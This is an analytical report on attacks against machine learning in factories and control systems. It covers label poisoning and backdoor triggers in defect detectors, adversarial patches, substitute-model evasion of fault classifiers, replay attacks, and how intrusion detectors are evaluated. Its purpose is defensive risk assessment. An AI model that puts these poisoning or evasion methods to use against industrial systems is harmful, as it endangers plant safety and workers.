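| Generic threat | Someone overloads the cloud service that runs an inspection model. The company pays people to inspect parts by hand for a day. | An intruder falsifies a motor's temperature readings. The motor pumps coolant around a reactor, so the reactor heats up. |
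| Deployment-dependent threat | Contract workers who label weld images fear that the model will replace them, and mislabel some on purpose. The company pays to relabel the images and retrain the model. | A cloud service can write set points to a glass furnace. An intruder at the cloud host changes the temperature faster than the furnace lining can withstand, and the lining cracks. |

Whether a threat is classed as generic or deployment-dependent depends partly on how precisely the analyst describes it. Poisoning is generic, but poisoning by resentful contract labellers can happen only where contractors label the data. The table is most useful for deciding whom to ask. A security team can find generic threats in a catalogue, but it needs somebody who knows the plant's contracts and network connections to find the deployment-dependent ones. It also needs a process engineer to identify the consequences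 specific to the plant.

### What practitioners say

Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners in 2022 to explain why they considered each attack relevant or irrelevant. The survey is now mostly of historical interest. The word "industry" in its title refers to commercial practice in general, not manufacturing, and the largest groups of participants worked in healthcare (13%) and IT security (11%). The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, and up to 35 of them were academics without industry experience.

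The table gives the most common reasons, with the number of replies in brackets.

| Attack | Why relevant | Why irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | It matters in our application (10) | Outsiders cannot reach the data (14) |
| Evasion | It would hurt the model's performance (11) | Outsiders cannot reach the data (11) |
| Membership inference | It would be a data breach (21) | It does not matter in our application (10) |
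| Model stealing | We would lose intellectual property (8) | It does not matter in our application (13) |

Respondents who dismissed attacks mostly did so because of facts about their deployment. For example, one considered poisoning unlikely because the company ran its own clinical studies, so outsiders had little chance to interfere. But another, who used AI for security, considered poisoning one of the best ways for attackers to avoid detection.

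The 15 respondents from IT security firms rated three attacks as more relevant than other respondents did: backdoors (p = 0.002), evasion (p = 0.02) and membership inference (p = 0.026). The group is small, and because several attacks were tested, only the backdoor result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. It is also unclear whether security firms face more danger or just know more about it, since respondents who knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried in general. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) also found that concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. However, it surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity.

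Newer surveys cover industrial companies directly, but their questions are more about safeguards than individual attacks. *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (Nozomi Networks, 2026) reports research by the analyst firm Takepoint in which only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations. Just over a third had controls to protect AI from manipulation, and 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them. Nozomi and another security vendor sponsored the research, and both benefit from alarming numbers because they sell products in this market. Still, the low figure for mapping is consistent with the SANS finding that some respondents did not know whether their AI could send commands.

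### Is a general catalogue still useful?

Because the risk depends so much on context, manufacturers have some reason to think a general list of attacks is pointless. Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains*, observe that practitioners struggle to apply high-level AI frameworks. Even a catalogue that covers impacts has to describe them broadly. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, link eleven attacks to impacts such as information leakage and system compromise, but "system compromise" could mean a poorly ventilated packing hall or an overheated reactor.

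How an attack works depends much less on the deployment than its risk does. Flipping a training label moves the threshold of a model that detects worn bearings by the same amount in a bakery as in a refinery. The deployment determines whether anyone can change the label and what happens when the model misses a worn bearing. An engineer who has never heard of model extraction has little reason to ask who can read a model's outputs, so the catalogue of attacks shows engineers which facts to look for.

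Practitioners also make mistakes when they judge attacks without knowing the preconditions. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews in which 24% of machine learning practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, five people dismissed evasion with arguments about their training data, such as its high quality. Good training data does not rule out evasion, because evasion happens after training.

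## What can attacks do to inspection, maintenance and process control?

Researchers have made a steel inspection model misjudge defects, distorted a maintenance model's forecasts, and halved the accuracy of models that diagnose faults in a simulated chemical plant. They mostly used stored images and recorded or simulated readings, and they measured wrong outputs, not scrap or injuries. Their results are good evidence of how the attacks work, but weaker evidence of how much harm an attack would do to a particular plant.

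### Poisoning a steel inspection model

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and assigns the object to a class. In steel inspection, the objects are surface defects such as scratches, and the box also shows the defect's size. The detector learns from images that people have labeled with boxes and classes.

In *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and the VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland corrupted the training data of a popular object detection model. They tried altering the images and altering the labels in a dataset from industrial steel manufacturing. They aimed to make the model misjudge how critical a defect is, misjudge its size, or miss it.

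Corrupting the labels of less than 12% of the training data could cause significant errors in size and criticality. Altering images had little effect on accuracy, even when the researchers poisoned more than half of the images in a class.

These two percentages are closer than they look, because one is a share of the whole dataset and the other a share of one class. In a dataset of 6,000 images divided equally among six kinds of defect, half of one class is 500 images, or about 8% of the dataset, while corrupting 12% of the dataset changes 720 images. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that corrupted labels do more damage than altered images, but not that they do so with fewer changes.

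The likely reason for the difference is that labels define the right answer. With one defect per image, training a detector means solving roughly this problem:

$$\min_w \sum_i \Big[ L_{\text{class}}\big(c_w(x_i),\, c_i\big) + L_{\text{box}}\big(b_w(x_i),\, b_i\big) \Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, and $c_i$ and $b_i$ are the class and box that a person assigned to it. The model, with parameters $w$, predicts the class $c_w(x_i)$ and the box $b_w(x_i)$. The two $L$ terms measure how far these predictions are from the person's labels.

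If an attacker shortens every box around a scratch in the training data by a fifth, the model is trained to underestimate scratch lengths by a fifth. A plant that rejects scratches of 10 mm or more would then accept any scratch shorter than 12.5 mm.

An attacker who alters $x_i$ but not its label only gives the model a harder image that is still correctly labelled. Engineers do this on purpose in adversarial training. In *Improving Robustness of Defect Detection models using Adversarial-based Data Augmentation*, García, García and colleagues tested it on YOLOv8, a widely used detector, with 5,000 images of defective laser welds on fuel-injection rails. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding real defects without reporting false ones. Adversarial training changed the score on ordinary test images only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.82, or to 0.86 when they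 also added random noise to the altered images.

Altered images are more dangerous when their labels are altered too. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) describes an attack that adds a trigger pattern to a few training images and deletes the boxes around some of the objects. A detector trained on these images can learn to overlook objects whenever the trigger is present.

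Corrupting labels should work as an attack in almost any plant that trains a detector on human annotations. The 12% figure probably won't apply elsewhere, because it depends on how many examples each class has, how similar the classes look and how consistent the original labels were.

Plants can also check a sample of labels for corruption. If 12% of all labels are corrupt, a random sample of 50 will contain at least one corrupt label about 99.8% of the time, but the reviewer still has to recognise it. A scratch labelled as a dent is easy to spot, while a bounding box that is a fifth too short may look like ordinary carelessness.

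### Fooling an inspection model in use

Most of the recent physical tests of evasion use a printed patch, a pattern that an attacker places on or near an object to confuse the detector. These tests involve cars, cups and people, not manufactured parts, so applying their results to a factory takes some inference.

An adversarial patch can remain effective when printed. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of detecting cars from the air, found that a realistic physical patch was nearly as effective as a digital one. The physical patch cut an undefended detector's confidence to 0.01, while a detector trained to resist such attacks stayed at 0.75. Motion blur weakened the patch only slightly, raising the undefended detector's confidence to 0.11, which is relevant to inspection cameras that photograph moving parts.

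Distance and lighting affect how well an adversarial patch works. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested detectors on 540 frames of a printed patch filmed with a phone. Average precision was 60% at the closest range and 85% at nine metres, so the attack weakened with distance. It also weakened in stronger light. An inspection camera is usually close to the part, which would help an attacker, but its lighting is often bright and controlled, which would make the attack less effective.

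Access to the site may help an attacker even more. *PAPLA*, a method from *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), develops the patch in front of the real camera instead of on a computer. The researchers used it to completely hide a cup that the detector had previously detected with full confidence, and found it more robust than designing a patch digitally and then printing it. A factory employee or visiting technician would have a much better chance of using this method than an outsider.

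Still, patches are an awkward way to get a bad part past inspection. Someone who can stick a patch on a casting can often hide the defect instead, and a strange printed pattern on bare metal looks suspicious. Patches seem more worrying where a camera watches people or vehicles, for example to stop a robot when someone comes near. Some defences could cause problems there too. One method in the 2025 comparison tended to mistake people for patches, which made the detector's predictions wrong.

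Ordinary image problems can also make detection much worse. García and colleagues degraded their weld images with simulated real-world disturbances at five levels of severity. The normally trained detector's score fell from 0.85 at the mildest level to 0.35 at the most severe. Their best training method raised these scores only slightly, to 0.87 and 0.37. A manufacturer may gain more from keeping the lens clean and checking the lamps than from defending against patches, at least if outsiders cannot reach the camera.

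### Predictive maintenance

There is less evidence on predictive maintenance, and it is older. Cassoli Bretones, Ziegenbein and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning use case in manufacturing*, examined a model running on-edge (on a device near the machine instead of in a distant data centre). This Darmstadt study showed that an attacker could change the model's forecasts by manipulating its data. The researchers were particularly concerned about operators who trust predictions without questioning them.

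*Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) studied adversarial changes to vibration signals, which it said no earlier work had done. It tested attacks meant to cause any wrong diagnosis and attacks meant to cause a particular one, and found that adversarial changes could easily make a model misdiagnose a machine.

The basic weakness exists in any plant where an attacker can alter the readings, but the effort required depends on how the model uses them. A model that forecasts failures from a month of hourly readings uses about 720 of them, so one false value may have little effect. The attacker would have to keep the false data consistent for days or weeks. One false value is enough to change the output of a model that judges each reading separately, like the bearing model with its single threshold.

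Running the model on an edge device also changes who can attack it, more than whether anyone can. An intruder in a vendor's cloud may be unable to reach the model, but a contractor who services the machine may be able to open the cabinet that holds the device.

An attacker can make a forecasting model give false warnings or miss real failures. A false warning makes the plant pay to replace a good part, but a technician who inspects the part usually notices the mistake. A missed warning is harder to discover because failures are rare. If a generator fails once every two years, a year without a warning is normal, so the operator can't infer from it whether the model still works. To find out, the plant would have to test the model regularly with recordings from past failures.

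### Fault diagnosis in a simulated chemical plant

There are more detailed experiments on fault diagnosis, where a model identifies which fault a process currently has. The usual test case is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993.

Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, used an extended version of this dataset with 28 types of fault and 100 simulation runs for each. They trained three neural networks with different designs to classify the process as normal or identify its fault, using 52 sensor values at each of 32 successive moments. The networks' accuracy on unaltered data was 0.89, 0.91 and 0.90.

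They then tried six ways of altering the data. The strength of an attack, $\epsilon$, was the largest change it could make to any value:

$$\max_{j,k} |x'_{jk} - x_{jk}| \le \epsilon$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is the true reading of sensor $j$ at moment $k$, and $x'_{jk}$ is the false one. The researchers scaled the readings so that each sensor had a standard deviation of 1. For a temperature sensor whose unscaled readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C, $\epsilon = 0.06$ allows a change of only 0.12 °C.

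The table gives results for the temporal convolutional network, a design for data that arrive in sequence. Its accuracy without an attack was 0.90.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Accuracy at ε = 0.015 | At ε = 0.06 | At ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing about the model | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| One calculated step (FGSM) | The whole model | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| The same step, calculated on a copy | Inputs and outputs | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
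| Many small steps (PGD) | The whole model | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| DeepFool | The whole model | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Carlini and Wagner | The whole model | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

The other two networks did little better. At $\epsilon = 0.06$, the five calculated attacks left one with an accuracy of 0.40 to 0.51 and the other with 0.41 to 0.49.

The third row is probably the most important for security. That attack used a substitute model trained on the victim's inputs and outputs, and it was nearly as effective as an attack using the real model. Pozdnyakov and colleagues considered it the easiest of the attacks to carry out and potentially the most dangerous. An intruder might find the necessary records in a data historian that stores both the readings and the diagnoses.

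However, the attacker also needs to change the readings, and in this test they could change all 1,664 values used for each diagnosis (52 sensors at 32 moments). In a real plant, that might require control of the server that collects the data. An intruder who controls only one field device could change far fewer values, though that might still be enough to cause a wrong diagnosis. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* tested attacks that change a single variable in Tennessee Eastman and steel-plate data, and found them effective against various classifiers.

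The first row of the table is about reliability as much as security. Random noise, with no attacker involved, reduced accuracy from 0.90 to 0.55 once it reached 6% of a sensor's normal variation. Installing a slightly noisier type of sensor could plausibly reduce accuracy in a similar way.

Accuracy also gives all mistakes the same weight. Calling a normal process faulty may cause an unnecessary stoppage, confusing two faults may send the technician to the wrong valve, and calling a fault normal may let it get worse. An analyst would need to know which kinds of mistakes the attack caused before estimating the harm.

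### What the defences cost

Adversarial training gave the most consistent protection in this benchmark. At $\epsilon = 0.06$, it kept the convolutional network's accuracy at 0.76 or 0.77 under all six attacks. But it also reduced accuracy on normal data from 0.90 to 0.77, so the plant would have a less accurate model even when it was not under attack.

One way to judge that price is to ask how often attacks would have to happen for the defence to improve average accuracy. Let $q$ be the share of diagnoses made under the many-step attack at $\epsilon = 0.06$. The unprotected network's accuracy is then $0.90(1-q) + 0.42q$, and the protected one's is $0.77(1-q) + 0.76q$. They are equal when

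$$q = \frac{0.13}{0.13 + 0.34} \approx 0.28$$

The protected model is more accurate overall only if an attacker interferes with more than 28% of all diagnoses, and few plants face attacks on that scale. But a mistake during an attack may do far more harm than an ordinary one, because the attacker can choose the worst moment for it. If it does 100 times as much harm, the break-even point falls to about 0.4%. The same defence could therefore be a poor choice for a model that schedules routine inspections and a good one for a model that helps protect a reactor.

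The defences that needed fewer resources were less reliable. Rounding the readings to 32 levels kept accuracy on normal data at 0.82, but the attack calculated on a copy still reduced accuracy to 0.54 at $\epsilon = 0.06$. Training a second network to imitate the first one's outputs held accuracy at 0.87 against the one-step attack at that strength, but at only 0.41 against the version calculated on a copy. A supplier who had tested only the first of these two attacks could have presented this defence as nearly complete protection.

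Pozdnyakov and colleagues also combined rounding with adversarial training. With both, the convolutional network still had an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.76 under most attacks, even at the highest strength, but the many-step attack reduced it to 0.42.

### From the simulator to a real plant

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested whether results from the Tennessee Eastman simulator carry over to a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The study used 11 anomaly detectors instead of fault classifiers and allowed them a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Blakely applied the same types of artificial disturbance, scaled to what was normal for each sensor, to recorded data from both the simulator and the facility.

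Some detection rates were much lower at the real facility than on the simulator. When an artificial oscillation was added to a flow, the best classical statistical detector flagged all the altered time points on the simulator but only 6% at the real facility. For slow sensor drift with dropouts, the best neural detector fell from 100% to 10%, while the best classical one stayed at 100%. Detectors that did well on one process tended to do well on the other, but the evidence for this was weak.

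The two processes differ in other ways besides one being simulated and the other real, so the study does not show how much of the drop comes from simulation. It still gives a good reason not to apply a percentage from the Tennessee Eastman process to another plant. The same caution applies to the accuracy figures from Pozdnyakov and colleagues. Small coordinated changes will probably fool a neural network in other plants too, but how large they must be will depend on the plant's sensors, noise and faults.

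### When advice becomes a command

All these tests ended with the model's wrong output. When a model controls a plant process, a wrong output changes the process, which then produces the next set of readings.

A simple controller also reacts to false data. Suppose it should hold a reactor at 90 °C, and an intruder makes the sensor read $b$ degrees too low. The controller adds heat until the reading is 90, so the true temperature settles at

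$$T = 90 + b$$

If the falsified reading is 4 degrees too low ($b = 4$), the reactor runs at 94 °C, which is 4 degrees too hot. This is bad, but the temperature error is no larger than the falsification, so a reading that is 0.1 degrees too low makes the reactor only 0.1 degrees too hot.

Giving a classifier control of equipment can turn a very small falsification into a large physical action. A classifier's output does not change in proportion to its inputs, so if several readings change by a tenth of a degree, its diagnosis may jump from "normal" to "loss of feed". An operator who receives that diagnosis as advice goes to check a flow meter. But if software closes a valve whenever the model reports a loss of feed, the valve closes because of a change that nobody would have noticed on a screen.

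Attackers can disrupt a process without attacking the model. Zemskov, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Security and Privacy of Digital Twins for Advanced Manufacturing*, describe a study in which researchers manipulated a controller's settings so that water pumps stayed off and a tank ran empty. An intruder who can already reprogram the controller gains little by fooling a model that advises it. Attacking the model is most useful to someone without that access, such as a supplier who can alter the input data but cannot log in to the control system.

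CISA and its partners recommend different safeguards for passive and active systems. They advise plants to put a passive system's recommendations through their existing process for approving changes. Where AI actively updates control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or other points at which a person can intervene. They also warn that AI may be too slow for the strict timing of some processes. This matters more when the AI takes part in control, because a correct command that arrives late may do as much harm as a wrong one.

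### How human checks wear out

The advantage of advice over commands depends on the person who receives the advice, and the agencies describe several ways that person can become less effective.

*Drift* makes the model's advice worse, often without any visible sign. An operator who learned to trust the model last year may not know that a new raw material has made it unreliable.

*Alarm overload* makes operators less attentive. The agencies warn that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime, distract operators and lead them to make further mistakes. By Blakely's figures, a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. A control room with 20 such models would get around 60 a day at the lower rate and nearly 580 at the higher one, which is too many to investigate carefully. An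 attacker could also trigger false alarms until operators start ignoring them.

*Dependence* weakens the operator's judgement. People who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. They may also misread the model's output and take the wrong action. An operator who approves every recommendation effectively lets an advisory model control the equipment, even though the software hasn't changed. A risk analysis should therefore cover how often operators reject the model's advice and whether they were right to do so. If they have rejected none in a year, the model may be excellent, but there is no evidence from that year that they would catch a bad recommendation.

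The agencies have a different reason for warning against the use of language models in safety decisions. These models can make up plausible but false information, including data, and may answer the same question differently each time because their developers usually build in some randomness. An operator could act on a pressure reading that the model made up. With prompt injection, an attacker may be able to choose the false information.

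Engineers can limit the answers a language model can give. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) tested language models on the Tennessee Eastman process, with instructions to use only the evidence provided, not to invent numbers, and to choose one diagnosis from a fixed list of normal operation and five faults. A fixed list stops a model from inventing a new kind of fault, but the model can still choose the wrong option, and this list had no option for falsified data.

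### Attack or ordinary failure?

Fault classifiers have the same limitation. The models that Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested could only classify data as normal or as a particular fault, so they had to label an attack as one or the other. Even an anomaly detector's alarm shows only that something is unusual. CISA and its partners recommend setting safe operating limits that can reveal drift, harmful changes to a model and security risks. Using the same limits for all three is efficient, but an alarm then has several possible causes.

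Operators usually need evidence from outside the model to tell them apart.

| What staff notice | Ordinary cause | Deliberate cause | What could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some defects in the training images have no box | An annotator overlooked them | Someone deleted the boxes | Edit history, or a pattern shared by the affected images |
| A temperature reading creeps upwards for weeks | The sensor is ageing | An intruder adds a growing error | A second thermometer, and the signal at the sensor itself |
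| The inspection model misses more defects | The lens is dirty | Someone replaced the model file | The raw images, and a comparison with the approved file |
| Set points change slightly and often | Operators are tuning the process | An intruder uses an operator's account | Login records and the operators' own account of the shift |

Attackers can choose changes that resemble ordinary problems. The 2022 backdoor study removed boxes partly because annotators often miss a few objects, so a human reviewer would probably see nothing suspicious. Blakely's disturbances included imitation sensor drift, gradual loss of precision and small set-point changes like those an operator might make. The best classical detectors flagged these three at both facilities, but this does not show that they could distinguish imitation drift from real drift, because a sensor that had really drifted in the same way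 would have produced the same readings.

None of the detectors that Blakely compared at the 0.1% limit caught a replay attack, in which an attacker substitutes earlier readings for the current ones. The old readings are real and probably normal, so they contain little that a detector would flag. A plant could search for exact repetitions, since sensor noise hardly ever repeats over a long period. But a faulty data connection can also resend old values, so an exact match would not prove an attack.

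Systems that keep a plant running through minor faults can also hide evidence of attacks. *Fault Tolerance vs. Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* found, again on Tennessee Eastman data, that masking small faults made operation more stable but significantly reduced the share of attacks a detector found. Operators would not want to remove this tolerance, because it prevents needless stoppages, but they could keep an unmasked copy of the readings for investigators.

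There is also a limit to how well an attacker can disguise a harmful process. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* points out that a small change may make an attack look normal while leaving it harmful, but a large enough change may turn it into harmless normal operation. This limit applies when the attacker alters the process itself. An attacker who alters only the reported readings can make the data look perfectly normal while the process goes badly wrong.

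An operator cannot tell an attack from a failure if the false data stay within the range of ordinary faults, there is no independent measurement to compare them with, and the records do not show who changed what. Many plants could meet all three conditions for at least some of their sensors. The agencies' advice to log the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines helps with the third condition. An investigator can then at least see whether a set-point change came from the model or from someone's account.

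Operators can stop relying on the model and check the process by other means before they know the cause, but they need to know it to choose the right repair. Recalibration fixes an ageing sensor but does not stop an intruder, who can adjust the false readings to match. If staff retrain a poisoned model on the same records, the errors return, and restoring a backup helps only if it dates from before the attack. Staff who assume every problem is drift may therefore repair the same model several times before anyone looks for an attacker.

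## How does machine learning detect intrusions in control systems, and what do test scores show?

An intrusion detector looks for attacks in data that are nearly always normal. Researchers have published many machine learning detectors with near-perfect test scores. Those scores depend heavily on where the data came from, how common attacks were and how the researchers split the data. A plant that installs one of these detectors may therefore get far worse results.

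### Network traffic and process measurements

Network traffic shows which devices exchange messages, how often, and with which protocols and commands. A detector that monitors this traffic can flag an unfamiliar laptop contacting the controllers before anything happens to the process. But it may miss a harmful command that an intruder sends from an engineer's workstation, because the message looks ordinary.

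Process measurements are the sensor readings and the states of valves, pumps and motors, often taken from the historian. They can reveal an attack whatever route the attacker took. For example, a tank that keeps filling while its inlet valve reads "closed" is suspicious even if every message on the network looks normal. But process measurements don't reveal an intruder who is only exploring the network or copying recipes.

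A plant would ideally use both network and process detectors, but researchers have little public data for testing them together. In *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 83 datasets and found that only 8.4% follow an attack from the business network into the control system. They also warn that matching scores do not show the two types of detector are equally good, because they use different evidence.

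### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

A signature is a written description of a known attack, such as a sequence of bytes from a piece of malware. Signatures need no machine learning, and their alarms are easy to explain, but they cannot detect an attack that nobody has described yet.

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of normal operation and attacks. Few plants have recorded enough attacks to train one, so the examples usually come from a laboratory, and the classifier may learn patterns specific to that laboratory.

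An anomaly detector needs only data from normal operation, which is often easier to collect than a comprehensive set of attacks, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026). It can in principle catch a completely new attack, but it can also flag a worn pump or a new product.

### From sensor readings to an alarm

One common kind of anomaly detector is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Ozbek and colleagues trained one on data from a water treatment plant. They scaled every reading to lie between 0 and 1 and cut the data into overlapping windows of 30 successive readings from 44 sensors and actuators. The network therefore has to rebuild 1,320 numbers from a much shorter summary. It can do this only by relying on patterns that recur in normal operation, so it rebuilds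 unusual windows badly. The reconstruction error measures how badly:

$$e = \frac{1}{wn}\sum_{k=1}^{w}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(x_{jk}-\hat{x}_{jk}\right)^2$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is the reading of sensor $j$ at moment $k$, $\hat{x}_{jk}$ is the network's reconstruction of it, $w$ is the number of moments in the window, and $n$ is the number of sensors. The detector raises an alarm if $e$ is above a threshold.

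Suppose a much simpler detector receives only a pump's speed and the flow through it at a single moment. In normal operation the two scaled readings are nearly equal, so the detector reduces them to their average. If the speed is 0.60 and the flow is 0.56, it rebuilds both as 0.58, and the mean squared error is 0.0004. If an intruder makes the flow read 0.20 instead, it rebuilds both as 0.40, and the error is 0.04, which is 100 times larger. A flow of 0.20 may be normal at a lower speed, in which case an alarm that checked each sensor's range separately would miss the change.

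The threshold matters as much as the model. Ozbek and colleagues chose the threshold that scored best on labelled data that included attacks. Engineers at a plant with no recorded attacks can't do this, but they can set the threshold according to how many false alarms they will tolerate. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the error that 99.9% of normal windows stay below. The engineers should measure these errors on normal data that the model did not train on, because a model usually reconstructs its training data more accurately than new data. A threshold set on the training data will probably cause more false alarms than planned.

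Some detectors use a score other than reconstruction error, and the choice of score determines which attacks a detector can miss. One detector in Blakely's comparison scores readings by how fast they change. A healthy sensor always has some noise, so its readings change more than those of a sensor that an attacker has frozen at a false value. This detector therefore ranked the frozen sensor as less suspicious than normal data. Another detector, which compared the levels of the readings, separated frozen sensors from normal data perfectly. Two detectors that measure different things may therefore protect a plant better than two that measure the same thing, even if the second pair has higher average test scores.

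### The SWaT testbed

The plant in the study by Ozbek and colleagues is the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, describe it as a full-scale model of a treatment facility, though it produces only five gallons of water a minute. Its first five stages take in raw water, add chemicals, filter the water, remove chlorine, and purify it by reverse osmosis. The sixth distributes the water and cleans the filter. The dataset contains values from 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers carried out 36 attacks, some of which aimed to make a tank overflow.

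Researchers like SWaT because it offers labelled attacks on real pumps and water, which hardly any company would allow in its own plant. They can also easily compare a new detector with published results on the same dataset. Of the 18 surveys that Kampourakis and colleagues reviewed, 12 cover SWaT, more than any other dataset.

SWaT's popularity is a problem because one testbed contains only certain kinds of attack. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis et al., 2026) compared SWaT with two other popular testbed datasets, WADI and HAI, sorting the attack data by how the readings behaved. Frozen readings were characteristic of SWaT, repeating patterns dominated WADI, and HAI had more sustained drift and oscillation. A high score on SWaT is therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice a slow drift.

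They also tested whether a standard classifier could tell these behaviours apart. On SWaT, its average score across categories was 85% when it only had to separate attacks from normal operation, but 38% when it had to identify the behaviour. Operators would want to know which behaviour they are seeing, since a sudden spike may call for an immediate shutdown and a slow drift for recalibration over several hours.

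### What factories have that SWaT lacks

SWaT makes one product, clean water, in a continuous process. Many factories make dozens of products, and what counts as normal changes with each. A detector trained only on product A may raise alarms during production of product B until somebody retrains it.

Batch recipes cause a related problem. A reactor might reach 80 °C every day during heating, but the same temperature during filling would be alarming. A detector needs the current recipe step as an input, or a window of data long enough to infer it. Maintenance can also look very much like an attack, because technicians disconnect sensors, run pumps by hand and open valves out of order. Kampourakis and colleagues list operator interaction, background noise and maintenance changes among the things testbeds may simplify.

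Engineers could train a separate model for each product, but a product that the plant makes twice a year would provide little training data. A single model for all products avoids that problem, but it has to accept a wider range of behaviour as normal, which makes attacks easier to miss. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes the same difficulty in simulations of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, where a detector trained in one operating mode will not necessarily work in another.

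Public data from real manufacturing are scarce. Only 13 of the 83 datasets (15.7%) in the 2026 review come from systems in ordinary operation, and most of those record consumer or office devices. The four from industrial categories cover energy management and buildings, and none of the four has attack labels.

Chemical engineers have recently published better data. *NoBOOM* includes labelled measurements from a running process at the chemical company BASF, along with data from laboratory and pilot plants. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) provides 119 experiments on a batch process. These datasets contain faults, not attacks. A security team could use them to estimate how many false alarms a detector would give under realistic conditions, but not how many attacks it would catch. They also don't cover discrete manufacturing, such as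 assembling cars or circuit boards.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of all readings that a detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure here. After Ozbek and colleagues cleaned the SWaT data, 12.14% of the 449,919 readings belonged to attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 87.86% accurate.

Researchers therefore use precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, and recall, the share of attacks that set off an alarm:

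$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of attack readings that the detector flags, $FP$ the number of normal readings it wrongly flags, and $FN$ the number of attack readings it misses. The F1 score combines the two measures and is high only if both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

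The table gives results for four of the 11 detectors that Ozbek and colleagues tested on SWaT. The autoencoder was scored on windows, and the others on single readings.

| Detector | What it measures | F1 | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | Reconstruction error over 30 readings | 0.88 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated a reading is compared with its neighbours | 0.88 | 14% |
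| Principal component analysis | Reconstruction error from a simple linear summary | 0.81 | 31% |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate a reading from the rest | 0.73 | 42% |

The top two detectors have almost the same F1 but make different mistakes. Calculated from the averages, precision is about 98% for the autoencoder and about 89% for the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor misses fewer attacks but gives more false alarms. A plant with a small security team might strongly prefer one of them despite their similar F1 scores.

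Recall also measures the share of attack readings that a detector flags, rather than the share of attacks it detects. Suppose a test contains one attack that lasts 90 minutes and nine that last a minute each. A detector that catches only the long one has a recall of 91%, even though it misses nine of the ten attacks. Conversely, a detector that flags only a fifth of the readings in a long attack has low recall but may still alert the operators within minutes. Kampourakis and colleagues recommend reporting results per attack as well as per reading, along with the detection delay and the number of false alarms per unit of time.

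### When attacks are rare

Precision depends on how common attacks are, and they are far more common in SWaT than in any plant that is still in business. If a share $\pi$ of readings are attacks, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table shows how scores change as attacks become rarer, for a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of attack readings and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal ones.

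| Share of readings that are attacks | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.14%, as in SWaT | 99% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 91% | 0.93 |
| 0.1% | 49% | 0.64 |
| 0.001%, or one in 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.02 |

In the last row, 10 million readings include 100 attack readings. The detector catches 95 of them but also flags about 10,000 normal readings, so fewer than one in 100 flagged readings comes from an attack. The share may be even lower in a factory, where attacks may be rarer than in this row. At one reading a second, the row's rate amounts to more than five minutes of attack every year.

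The number of false alarms hardly depends on how rare attacks are. A detector that checks one reading a second checks 86,400 a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives about 86 false alarms a day, enough to wear out the people who check them. If one reading in 100,000 is an attack, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001%, or less than one false alarm a day, for half of its alarms to be real.

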